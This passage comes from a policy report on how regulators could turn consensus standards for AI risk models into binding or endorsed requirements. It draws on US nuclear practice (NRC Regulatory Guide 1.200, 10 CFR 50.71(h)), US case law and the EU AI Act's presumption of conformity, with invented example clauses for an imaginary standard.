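- following the rule would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating gain in quality and safety.

The agency can separately grant relief from an inspection requirement that is impractical at a particular plant, and may impose a substitute. The company can request this relief up to 12 months after the inspection period ends.

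The developer that prefers language models to human experts would therefore need permission in advance. To get it on the first ground, the developer would have to show that the language models' estimates are good enough. It could compare the two methods on past cyberattacks, where the answers are known, but the results would be weaker evidence about attacks that have never happened. A developer that cannot find enough experts with the right security clearance might apply on the hardship ground.

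Developers should rarely need to request alternative methods under a mature standard, but under a new one they might need them for half of their estimates. The regulator would then be judging methods one by one instead of relying mainly on the standard.

Many requirements for risk models would also be hard to enforce because they call for judgement. Proving in court that a developer failed to "consider a sufficient range of attackers" is much harder than measuring a weld. Companies on the standards committee would know that each "must" could become a legal duty, so they would have a reason to push for "should". The committee might also replace a vague but important requirement with one that is easy to check but less useful, such as a minimum number of experts.

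A regulator that incorporates a standard can make some of its optional provisions mandatory. For example, one existing Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) condition makes an optional appendix on pipe clamps mandatory for anyone who installs such a clamp. An AI regulator could do the same for selected recommendations, provided that they are precise enough to enforce.

The NRC makes ASME's pressure vessel rules binding through 10 CFR 50.55a. Despite its decades of experience in risk modelling, it has not done the same with the nuclear PRA standard, which it endorses in a guide instead.

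This is a reason to incorporate only part of the standard for AI, not to rule out incorporation. Under the circular, using part of a standard counts as using it, so an agency could start with the easily checked requirements that suit a phased power of rejection, such as required scenarios and stated assumptions. It could also require a review by qualified people who did not build the risk model, and leave the rules on producing estimates voluntary for now. The binding part would give a reviewer the material needed to challenge an estimate, though it would not prove that the estimate was right.

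### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies of their standards. Once a regulation incorporates a standard, people may have to pay to read part of the law. Critics object that citizens should be able to read and debate any rule that binds them.

Federal law requires only that an incorporated standard be "reasonably available" to the class of persons affected. Petitioners asked the Office of the Federal Register to interpret this as free online access. The Office refused in *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), arguing that it lacked the authority and that a free-access rule could force agencies to write their own standards, contrary to the 1995 Act. It did start requiring agencies to summarise each standard and discuss its availability.

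It also declined to define the "class of persons affected", and suggested that the phrase could mean only those who must comply. For a frontier AI rule, that might be a handful of companies, and the people exposed to the risk would have no clear right to see the standard.

Courts have made it easier to access standards incorporated into law. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025), federal appeals courts disagree on whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The Fifth Circuit held in 2002 that model building codes enter the public domain as law, while the Second and Ninth Circuits have held that government adoption does not automatically end copyright. More recent cases have mostly avoided that question and have been decided on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of protected works.

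In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit sided with a non-profit that had posted standards incorporated into law online. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* describes the ruling as holding that fair use protects non-commercial publication of such standards.

The Third Circuit extended similar reasoning to a for-profit company in April 2026. UpCodes runs a website of building codes and had posted ten standards by ASTM, a large standards body. The court upheld a lower court's refusal to make UpCodes stop while the case continued, finding that the company's fair use defence would probably succeed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the reasons. UpCodes was informing people of the law, the standards were factual, and readers needed the whole text to comply. The court also accepted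 that UpCodes could copy non-mandatory passages, since they can help explain the mandatory ones.

ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and the court could not tell whether free copies of old editions hurt sales of new ones. Lost sales matter because a standards body that loses too much money may stop writing standards. The ruling is preliminary, so better evidence on sales could still change the outcome.

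Congress might legislate on the copyright in incorporated standards. Senators reintroduced the Pro Codes Act in March 2026, after earlier versions failed. Under the bill, standards would keep their copyright after incorporation as long as anyone could read them free on a public website, according to *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). ASME opposes the bill, arguing in *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026) that it would weaken the copyright protection that pays for standards.

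For AI, a simpler answer would be for the legislature to fund the expert committee from public money or a levy on developers, and require free publication in return. Sales would never fund a risk-model standard. If 50 organisations each paid $300 for a copy, the standards body would earn $15,000, which would cover little of the cost of running the committee. The free version should be downloadable and searchable. The Office warns in its handbook that read-only access may not be enough once a rule is final, since the regulated parties need to use the standard, not only read it.

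### Private lawmaking and "the latest edition"

The other main objection is that a private committee ends up making law. Whether this is right depends on how the regulation refers to the standard. If it names the first edition, officials can read that text and invite comments on it before deciding to adopt it. If it names "the latest edition", the committee can change developers' legal duties without a government decision.

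Part 51 rules out the second approach in federal regulations. Congress could try it in a statute, but would face constitutional limits on delegating power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set binding hours and wages for the rest of their industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them.

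The Court returned to the issue in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and telecoms companies must pay into it. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need, and this estimate helps determine the size of the payments. The challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decisions.

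A regulation that adopts a named edition of a risk-model standard fits comfortably within that reasoning, because the committee proposes the text and the agency chooses whether to make it law. A regulation that automatically adopts the latest edition looks more like *Carter Coal*, especially if employees of the leading developers sit on the committee and their smaller competitors have to follow the standard.

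A compromise would let each new edition take effect unless the agency objects within, say, 90 days, but this would carry more legal risk than the FCC scheme the Court upheld. Under that scheme, the FCC's rules treat the company's projections as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. However, the FCC's chair appoints the company's board, and the FCC can overturn the company's decisions. No agency has that kind of control over an independent standards body. The compromise would also need a statute that overrode Part 51.

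An agency can keep up with new editions of the standard more safely by leaving the decision with officials. They can adopt an uncontroversial edition by direct final rule, or authorise a developer to use it as an alternative until the regulation is updated.

Even then, officials can adopt a named edition without reading it closely. Since 1999, the NRC's commissioners have required any rule that adopts a consensus standard to identify and justify each part the agency leaves out. For AI, the agency should also have to justify the important parts it keeps. Many experts in AI risk modelling work for the companies that the standard would bind, so a committee's agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it would be in a field with more independent experts.

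## Endorsing the standard with exceptions, as the US nuclear regulator does

The NRC endorses the nuclear PRA standard in Regulatory Guide 1.200, its guide on when PRA results are acceptable. There, NRC staff describe what a good PRA contains, compare the standard with that description and list the changes they want. The guide is voluntary, but a company that follows the standard with those changes can expect a lighter review.

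### The regulator's own criteria come first

NRC staff start with their own criteria for a "base PRA", the risk model that a company draws on when it asks the agency for a decision. The criteria cover:

- scope, meaning which measures of risk the PRA uses, which operating states it includes (such as full power or shutdown) and which hazards (such as fires, floods and earthquakes);
- technical elements, meaning the analyses it must contain, such as which events could start an accident, how operators might err and how often equipment fails;
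- level of detail, which must at least be enough to show where systems depend on one another;
- match to the plant, meaning how closely the PRA represents the plant as the company has built it and runs it.

The NRC staff consider a probabilistic risk assessment incomplete if it lacks any of the technical elements. The minimum level of detail matters because a coarse model can hide a shared weakness. For example, two backup pumps can look independent in a model that leaves out the power supply they share.

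The standard is then one way of satisfying these criteria. Setting the criteria first lets the agency check the standard against them, whereas staff who worked only from the committee's text could easily miss a subject the committee had left out. The criteria also help a company that prefers another method, because it knows what the method has to achieve.

An AI regulator could publish criteria of this kind before any consensus standard existed, so that the standards committee would know what its text had to satisfy. The NRC's staff described the minimum attributes of an acceptable PRA in a July 2000 paper, but the NRC did not issue the first version of the guide, for trial use, until February 2004.

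### What makes a standard fit to endorse

The guide also lists seven principles that ASME and ANS used when they wrote their PRA standards. NRC staff regard them as an acceptable basis for any national PRA standard:

1. The criteria are clear enough for decision-makers to judge how far they can rely on a PRA.
2. The standard rests on current good practice, as described in publicly available documents.
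3. It can define categories to suit different uses of a PRA.
4. It defines completely what is technically required and, where appropriate, names acceptable methods.
5. It requires peer review, which must also cover methods that the standard does not name.
6. It deals with keeping the PRA up to date.
7. It is a "living document" that does not impede research and is easy to update.

Staff adjusted even these principles, adding the word "as-designed" to the one on updating so that it also applies to plants not yet built.

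The principle on public documents would be among the hardest to satisfy for AI. Developers keep many of their test results confidential, and a full account of how to measure how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. The reason for the principle still applies to AI, because people may rely on the standard for safety decisions. A committee could publish the method and keep the individual test tasks secret, but outsiders would then have to trust someone else's assurance that the tasks were good.

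Completeness is also difficult, since experts do not agree on how to estimate AI risks. But the nuclear standard mostly specifies what a PRA must include, not how to do it, and leaves peer reviewers to judge methods it doesn't name. Similarly, a committee on AI risk models could require developers to support every estimate with evidence and explain how they combined that evidence, without prescribing either Bayesian networks or step-by-step models.

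### Three positions on each requirement

NRC staff go through the standard and take one of three positions on each requirement:

- "No objection" means that they accept it as written.
- "No objection with clarification" means that they accept it but find the wording unclear or ambiguous, so they state how they understand it.
- "No objection subject to a qualification" means that they have a technical concern, and they state the change that would resolve it.

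A table published by Sandia, a US national laboratory, lists the issue, the position and the resolution for each entry. One entry covers the standard's definitions. NRC staff had no objection to these in Revision 2 of the guide (2009), but in Revision 3 (2020) they changed their position to a clarification and endorsed the NRC's own definitions of several terms, including "assumption" and "PRA upgrade".

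A company must have upgrades to its PRA peer reviewed, but routine maintenance needs no new review, so the definition of an upgrade determines which changes are reviewed. The standard had defined an upgrade as a new method, or a significant change in scope or capability, that affected the significant accident sequences. The replacement definition covers the use of a method that is new to the company's PRA, the use of an old method in a new context, and changes that make further requirements of the standard apply. This leaves less room to argue about what is significant. Under the old wording, an AI developer that replaced its expert panel with language models could have avoided a review by arguing that its main scenarios had not changed, but the new wording would require a review even if they had not.

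A qualification goes further than a clarification because it changes what the standard requires. A company that follows the committee's original text on a qualified point has not followed the method the staff endorsed.

A regulator can also endorse documents that are not consensus standards. In Revision 3, the NRC endorsed all of an industry guide to peer review, but only parts of a document by a group of reactor owners. This flexibility would be useful for AI, where an industry body might produce a good method for one step of a risk model years before a committee finishes a whole standard.

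### What the guide changes for a company

The guide contains words such as "require" because the standard does, but the NRC states that these words do not make the guide mandatory. Issuing the guide also does not impose the standard on existing plants. To do that, the NRC's backfitting rule would generally require it to show that the change would substantially improve safety and that the improvement would justify the cost. The NRC can make the guide binding on a single company by writing it into that company's licence.

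A company gets a narrower review when it supports a request with a PRA that meets the endorsed standard and has been peer reviewed. NRC staff do not need to examine the whole base PRA in depth. They can concentrate on the key assumptions and the concerns that peer reviewers raised, where these are relevant to the request.

The guide also treats shortfalls more leniently than a binding standard would. A few isolated mistakes do not necessarily mean that a company has missed a requirement, although a systematic failure does. Either way, the company must correct the fault or show that it is irrelevant to the decision, and document what it did.

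Following the standard does not guarantee approval. For example, analysts do not normally include pipe failures in a base PRA, but the NRC expects to see them when a company asks to change how it inspects its pipes. The standard may also fit a new situation badly. The committee wrote the endorsed edition for reactors already in operation, and a reactor that exists only as a design cannot meet some of its requirements, so the NRC issued supplementary guidance. A standard for publicly released AI systems could have the same problem with a system still in training, which has no records of use yet.

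An agency can revise guidance more easily than a regulation, but it may not do so. Revision 3 endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, although ASME and ANS have published a 2024 edition. NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last updated in August 2025, shows no Revision 4. According to the same page, NRC usually reviews a guide about every ten years, which would be far too long an interval for AI.

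### A regulation that points to endorsed standards

If the NRC had only the guide, a company could avoid the standard by never making a request that relied on a PRA. The agency partly closes this gap with 10 CFR 50.71(h), which covers companies with a combined licence. Most US reactors have an older kind of licence, so the rule does not cover them.

This regulation, mentioned earlier, requires a PRA by the first loading of fuel and an upgrade every four years. eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires the first PRA to cover the initiating events (events that could start an accident) and operating modes "for which NRC-endorsed consensus standards on PRA exist" one year before the scheduled loading date. Each upgrade must cover the events and modes in the standards endorsed as of one year before that upgrade.

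Suppose a company plans to load fuel on 1 June 2030. If the NRC endorses a standard for accidents during shutdown in May 2029, the company's first PRA has to include those accidents. If the NRC endorses it in September 2029, the company can leave them out until the PRA's first upgrade in June 2034, almost five years after the endorsement.

The regulation does not name an edition of the standard, so the NRC can extend the duty by endorsing a new standard, without amending the regulation. A new standard from the standards committee does not extend the duty until the NRC endorses it.

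The duty in 50.71(h) requires a PRA to cover certain events and modes, but does not expressly require it to meet the standard's detailed requirements. The NRC only advises companies to meet those, saying in its guide that they "should" meet all of them when they update their PRAs. A company could therefore comply with 50.71(h) by covering the required events and modes using its own methods, as long as the result was recognisably a PRA.

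The duty also has a gap wherever no endorsed standard exists. The edition that the guide endorses covers reactors running at power, so accidents during shutdown appear to fall outside the duty for now. By the time a company applies to renew its licence, however, the regulation requires its PRA to cover all modes and all initiating events, even those without a standard.

#### The text after the rule changes of 2025 and 2026

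An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so a drafter who wants to copy 50.71(h) should check that it still exists. It still existed on 16 July 2026, and section 50.71 had not been amended since December 2024.

Two proposals could still affect the PRA duty. The executive summary of NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, lists many major changes but does not mention the duty. Power Magazine reported that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the changes in the second proposal, from September. They include less routine reporting and recordkeeping, which is the general subject of section 50.71, but the list does not mention the PRA duty. A final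 rule from October covers a separate subject, the use of evidence from government reactor projects in licence applications, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026).

NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a staff working draft of Revision 4, describes a planned rule that would have extended the duty to new reactors with the older kind of licence. The rule would have given companies five years from the endorsement of a standard, or from first loading fuel, to upgrade their PRAs. The draft was never an official position, and the July 2026 text of 50.71(h) contains neither change.

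#### Two other ways to write the pointer

In March 2026, the NRC unveiled Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, which Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes as the first new licensing framework since 1989. Part 53 requires a company to upgrade its PRA or other risk evaluation "in conformance with generally accepted methods, standards, and practices" that the NRC has endorsed or otherwise found acceptable (eCFR). This requirement applies to the quality of the evaluation as well as its coverage. It also allows methods that no standards body has adopted.

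Another regulation lets companies sort a plant's equipment by its importance to safety and treat the less important items less strictly. According to the eCFR text, a company that does this must have its PRA peer reviewed against a standard or set of criteria that the NRC has endorsed. Because only the review is binding, the company must learn where it fell short before using the scheme, but it need not show that it met every requirement.

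### Applying the method to AI

An AI regulator could borrow all three parts of the nuclear arrangement: its own criteria, a table of positions and a short binding duty.

The criteria could follow the NRC's headings. Under scope, the regulator would list the harms, attackers and stages of use that a risk model must cover, including use inside the company. The technical elements would include building scenarios, estimating each step and expressing uncertainty. Under level of detail, a risk model would need to be detailed enough to show where one mistake affects several steps, as when a developer underestimates an AI system's ability both to break into a network and to avoid detection.

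The criterion that a risk model match the plant would become a criterion that it match the AI system. The model should describe the system with the tools, safeguards and access that users will have. A developer would fail this criterion if it modelled an early version without internet access and then released the system with it. The criterion would need more attention than in nuclear regulation because a developer can change an AI system overnight.

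The table of positions for XYZ 100, the imaginary standard from the earlier example regulation, might look like this. All the requirements are invented too.

| Requirement in XYZ 100 | Position | Reason | Text that the regulator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every assumption that could change the decision. | No objection | It meets the regulator's criteria. | As written |
| Consider all relevant attackers. | Clarification | "Relevant" could mean only those who are active today. | Consider all relevant attackers, including those who could act only with the AI system's help. |
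| A scenario may be left out if the developer judges it unlikely. | Qualification | Many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk. | A scenario may be left out if a cautious estimate puts its expected harm below $100,000 a year, and that of all omitted scenarios together below $1 million. |
| (Nothing on theft of the system by the developer's own staff) | Addition | The regulator's criteria include theft by insiders. | Include at least one scenario in which an employee steals the system. |

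The clarification would have exposed the error in the earlier hospital example, where a developer forgot the 20 criminal groups that its AI system brought in. The qualification addresses how omitted scenarios add up. Omitting twenty scenarios, each with an expected harm of $1 million a year, would lower the total by $20 million a year, more than the entire $15 million threshold in that example.

The last row goes beyond the three nuclear positions. A table that follows the standard line by line has no natural row for something the standard leaves out, so the regulator should also check each of its own criteria for a matching requirement in the standard.

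If a standard had 200 requirements and each took two working days to assess, five specialists would need about four months. That is manageable for a new regulator, and much less work than writing a standard from scratch.

The binding duty could be brief:

> Before releasing a covered model, a developer must prepare a risk model. The risk model must cover every harm and type of use for which the regulator endorsed a standard at least 90 days before the release. A qualified person who did not build the risk model must review it against the endorsed standard or other criteria the regulator has accepted. From 1 January 2030, the risk model must cover every harm listed in the Schedule, whether or not an endorsed standard exists.

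This draft combines the coverage duty in 50.71(h) with a compulsory peer review. The developer would not have to meet every requirement in the standard, so it could still use language models in place of the expert panel if the reviewer assessed them. The draft allows 90 days rather than the NRC's full year because a year's delay could exempt several generations of AI systems. Without the date in the draft's last sentence, companies on the standards committee could postpone a duty by delaying the part of the standard on a difficult harm, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

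A guide, like an incorporated standard, gives the agency no new powers, so the penalty and the power to reject a poor risk model would have to come from the statute. The nuclear guide works largely because companies need the NRC's permission for many things and want it quickly.

### Is the guidance really voluntary?

Critics argue that this kind of guidance binds companies in practice but lacks the safeguards of a regulation, most importantly public comment. Federal law doesn't require public comment on general statements of policy or documents that only interpret existing rules. An agency can therefore be tempted to put a new demand in a guide and call it voluntary, expecting companies to conclude that refusing would be unwise.

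The leading case is *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued guidance to state officials on how often factories and power plants should monitor their emissions. The existing regulation let officials add monitoring to a permit only if the underlying emission standard required no periodic testing. In the guidance, the EPA told them to check whether the testing in existing standards was sufficient and to add more if it was not. The EPA argued that the guidance was not binding, and it had included a disclaimer to that effect at the end. The court dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate. It found that the EPA treated the guidance as binding and had in effect amended its regulation, so it set the guidance aside.

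Two years later, the same court decided a case closer to risk models, *General Electric v. EPA* (2002). It concerned a guidance document on how companies should assess the health risks of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, when they applied to clean them up or dispose of them by an alternative method. The document gave applicants a choice of approaches to calculating the risk, but the court read it as ruling out any others. It held that the document was a binding rule and that the EPA should have taken public comments before issuing it. An AI regulator that accepted only the endorsed methods would be open to the same challenge, even if it called its guide voluntary.

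The D.C. Circuit has since put more weight on formal legal effect. *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014) concerned EPA guidance on permits for surface coal mines. The court accepted that mining companies might feel pressure to comply, but the guidance did not legally require them or the state authorities to do anything, so the companies could not challenge it until an agency refused a permit.

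Regulatory Guide 1.200 looks fairly safe under these decisions. The NRC remains open to other methods, and a lighter review is a benefit rather than a penalty. The agency also released *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1362* (2020) for public comment in June, published responses to the comments and issued the final guide that December. Taking comments removes much of the objection, and the process took only six months.

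Developers would still face practical pressure to follow the guide. If an ordinary review takes two months and one for an alternative method takes a year, few AI developers will choose the alternative, because the delay could make a system obsolete before its release. A regulator that wants its guide to be voluntary in practice should set a deadline for reviewing alternatives and publish the ones it accepts, so that later applicants can use them. If it has accepted none after several years, a court would have good reason to doubt that it is open to them.

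The objection is stronger when a guide is combined with a binding pointer. If a regulation requires risk models to cover whatever the endorsed standards cover, endorsing a new standard changes what companies must legally do. *National Mining* then offers little protection, because the endorsement has a legal effect of its own. The NRC could answer that 50.71(h) went through public comment, and that companies knew from the start that their duties would grow as the agency endorsed more standards. That answer is reasonable if the pointer concerns only coverage, but weaker for a pointer like the one in Part 53, which also brings in the methods.

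A new AI statute could avoid most of this dispute by expressly authorising the regulator to endorse standards with legal effect and requiring public comment on each endorsement and its table of positions. It should also let people challenge an endorsement in court as soon as the regulator makes it. Otherwise, a developer could sue when the regulator rejected its risk model, but people who thought the endorsed standard too weak might never get a decision they could challenge.

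The statute should also state the underlying duty clearly. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If the law only tells developers to "assess risks", and a regulator uses a guide to interpret this as a duty to build a full risk model, a judge may disagree.

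## Giving the standard a presumption of conformity under EU law

Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to have met the law, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Endorsement by the NRC does not shift the burden of proof in this way.

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by specifying in law what a product must achieve and leaving the technical detail to European standards. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets out the general procedure, and Article 40 of the AI Act applies it to AI.

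### From the request to the Official Journal

Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce a harmonised standard, so the Commission could not directly cite an American document such as the imaginary XYZ 100. One of the three bodies would have to write a European version, which it could base on an international standard if one existed.

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, set out the procedure:

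1. The Commission drafts a request that names the legal duties to cover and a delivery date. Representatives of the national governments must approve it. The standards bodies can refuse the request but usually accept.
2. Experts from the national standards bodies draft the text in a technical committee.
3. The national bodies comment and vote on a complete draft. This stage is called the enquiry.
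4. They vote on the revised text. A "no" can send it back for redrafting.
5. The European body publishes the standard.
6. The Commission assesses the standard against its request and the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption begins only with the citation. Before that, the document is an ordinary voluntary standard.

After the enquiry, the experts sometimes settle a dispute by deleting the disputed passage, which can leave a standard that covers less than the Commission requested. In a risk-model standard, they would probably delete the rules on estimation first, because experts disagree about those most.

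In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards using a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The officials found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

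A risk-model standard would fit that checklist badly, because two competent teams can follow the same method and still reach different estimates, and because compulsory review by a qualified outsider is a requirement about people rather than a product. But Article 55 also places its duties on the company, so the Commission would need to adapt the checklist anyway. It has already requested a standard on how providers of high-risk systems organise their quality management, which suggests that it can make this kind of change.

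The Commission also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to support the Act's duty on quality management, but decided against it because the standard and the Act have different aims and concepts of risk. A committee that wants its risk-model standard cited in Europe should therefore start from the definition of risk in Article 3 of the Act.

### What the presumption covers

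Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model that conforms to cited standards "or parts thereof" is presumed to meet the Act's obligations, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

The limit matters because a risk-model standard would cover little of Article 55(1) beyond the assessment of systemic risks. A developer could follow the standard fully and still have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. The presumption also wouldn't apply to risks the standard left out. If the standard covered cyberattacks but not an AI system escaping its developer's control, the developer would have to support its analysis of escape with its own evidence.

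Each harmonised standard has an annex, known as Annex Z, that records which of its clauses support which legal provisions. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that this mapping should be done clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. For a risk-model standard, one entry might link the clauses on cyberattack scenarios to the duty to assess systemic risks, but only for cyber risks.

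Article 55(2) grants the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, so the presumption can apply to a risk-model standard, which would govern how a company analyses risk. Article 40(1) alone would leave this open to dispute. It refers to models that conform to a standard, and a lawyer could argue that no AI model can conform to a standard for how companies analyse risk.

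### Partial citation, restrictions and objections

The Commission can cite only some parts of a standard, or cite the standard with a restriction that removes the presumption of conformity on a particular point.

In January 2025, the Commission attached a restriction when it cited three cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138. The standards allowed products whose users could choose not to set a password, and the restriction denies such products the presumption of conformity.

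A restriction could deal with the weak clause in XYZ 100 that lets a developer leave out any scenario it judges unlikely:

> Clause 7.3 of this standard does not confer a presumption of conformity where a developer omits a scenario without estimating its expected harm.

A developer learns less from a European restriction than from an NRC "qualification", because the restriction may only remove the presumption of conformity. If so, the developer has to work out for itself what would satisfy the law.

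A member state or the European Parliament can challenge a standard by lodging a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults experts. If it has not yet cited the standard, it can do so with or without a restriction, or refuse. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. After a withdrawal, developers that relied on the standard must show compliance in some other way.

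Companies, researchers and campaign groups cannot lodge a formal objection. If they think a cited risk-model standard is too weak, they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act.

### Rebutting the presumption

Bisconti and Galisai explain that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of evidence but leaves the legal obligation in place. The Commission was less careful in its reply to the Ombudsman, where it described manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". Taken literally, that would mean the presumption could not be rebutted.

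The text of the Act supports the view that the presumption can be rebutted. Article 40 uses the word "presumed", whereas the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added a provision under which certain high-risk systems "shall be deemed to comply" with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The legislators evidently had a stronger word available. But the Act sets out no special procedure for rebutting a presumption, so much of what follows is inference.

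Take the developer in the hospital example, which overlooked the 20 criminal groups that its AI system brought in, and suppose that the Commission has cited XYZ 100. How hard the presumption is to overcome would depend on the clause about attackers:

- If the clause requires developers to consider groups that could act only with the AI system's help, the developer has not followed the standard and gets no presumption on that point.
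- If XYZ 100 does not deal with the number of attackers at all, the presumption does not reach the error, because the standard does not cover it.
- If the clause lets developers count only groups that are active today, the developer has followed it. The Commission would have to prove that the assessment was inadequate anyway, perhaps by testing whether unskilled people could carry out the attack with the system.

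In the last case, the Commission would have to do much of the risk modelling itself. It would also struggle to fine the developer, since Article 101 requires an intentional or negligent breach and the developer had followed a standard that the Commission approved. Before citing a risk-model standard, the Commission should therefore read it as carefully as it would read an individual risk model, since every developer who follows the standard may repeat the same error.

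The presumption would not protect a dangerous AI system. After an evaluation, the Commission can request mitigation because of the risk the system poses, even if the developer has broken no rule.

### Fitting graded requirements into a yes-or-no test

Graded requirements complicate the presumption of conformity, because a developer either conforms to the relevant part of a standard or does not. If XYZ 100 offers Level 1 and Level 2, a developer that meets Level 1 has, on a simple reading, conformed to the standard. It could then claim the full presumption for a public release that ought to require Level 2. Article 55(1) would not show which level the release requires, because it contains a single duty to assess systemic risks and no scale of rigour.

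A standard can have graded levels and still give a presumption of conformity, as an example from machine safety shows. EN ISO 13849-1, a harmonised standard for the safety-related controls of machines, has five performance levels, from *a* to *e*. It includes a method for choosing the level, based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Conformity is still a matter of yes or no, because the rule for choosing the level is one of the requirements. A designer who builds a level *b* control where the method calls for level *d* has not conformed.

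A risk-model standard could do the same:

> The developer shall meet Level 2 before publishing a model's weights or offering the model to the general public. The developer shall meet at least Level 1 before any other use outside the team that built the model.

The analogy is imperfect because the levels for machine controls correspond to failure rates, which engineers can estimate from test data, while the levels for risk models would rest on judgements about evidence. The legal mechanism would still be the same.

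A standards committee that includes developers' employees is poorly placed to write that rule, because how much rigour a public release requires is partly a political choice. The Commission could instead set the levels in its request and leave the committee to write the requirements for each. National governments would then have a say in the choice through the procedure for requests. If the committee returned a weaker rule, the Commission could restrict the citation so that Level 1 gave no presumption for a public release.

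Bisconti and Galisai suggest another structure for AI standards, in which a general standard would define methods and evidence, and separate profiles would set the thresholds for each field of use, such as medicine or transport. For risk models, the general standard would define the two levels, and profiles for cyberattacks and biological weapons would specify when each level applied. The Commission could cite the cyber profile while experts were still arguing about biological weapons. However, each profile would have to go through all six steps, which is a serious drawback given how long they take.

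The presumption also treats small shortfalls differently than the US guide does. The developer in the earlier example, which met 197 of 200 requirements, has broken no rule, since the standard is voluntary, but it may have lost some or all of the presumption. If Annex Z links the 200 requirements as a block to the duty to assess risks, the Commission could argue that the developer has no presumption. If the annex links them in small groups, the developer can keep the presumption for the groups it has met, under the words "or parts thereof". A committee that wants graded requirements to work should link them in small groups.

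### No standard yet for general-purpose models

The European Commission's existing request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, the first of which is risk management. Because the risk management standard would support the rules for high-risk systems, it would not give the developer of a general-purpose model a presumption of conformity under Article 55.

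CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of 30 April 2025. The new request gave them until 31 August, barely ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said it had still not cited any standard written for the AI Act and had urged the two bodies to deal with the delay. The Parliament and Council later postponed the high-risk duties, partly because of the delay. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

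Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models because it wanted to test the code of practice first. The delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The pace of the high-risk work makes that date plausible. The Commission adopted its first request in May 2023 and had cited no standards 33 months later. At the same pace, a request for general-purpose models adopted in January 2027 would still have produced no cited standard in October 2029.

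The Digital Omnibus did not change this position. It added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, but these standards are meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and existing product laws together. They do not cover general-purpose models.

The Commission arguably already has a duty to request a standard. Article 40(2) says that it "shall issue, without undue delay" requests covering the high-risk requirements "and, as applicable," the obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission can reply that "as applicable" leaves the timing to its judgement. That reply is reasonable for now, because the existing request defines the state of the art by reference to consolidated findings and accepted good practice. Experts in AI risk modelling do not yet have much of either, so a premature standard could give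 legal protection to a weak method.

Experts already broadly agree that developers should record their assumptions and revise a risk model when the evidence changes. The Commission could request a short standard on those points now and add estimation later. Article 40(1) would limit the presumption of conformity to what the short standard covered.

### The code of practice

Until there is a harmonised standard, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused.

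Measure 3.3 of the code's safety and security chapter deals with risk modelling. For each systemic risk it has identified, a signatory promises to:

- use risk-modelling methods that are at least state of the art;
- build on the scenarios it has already developed for that risk;
- take account of the information it has gathered, including the results of its model evaluations.

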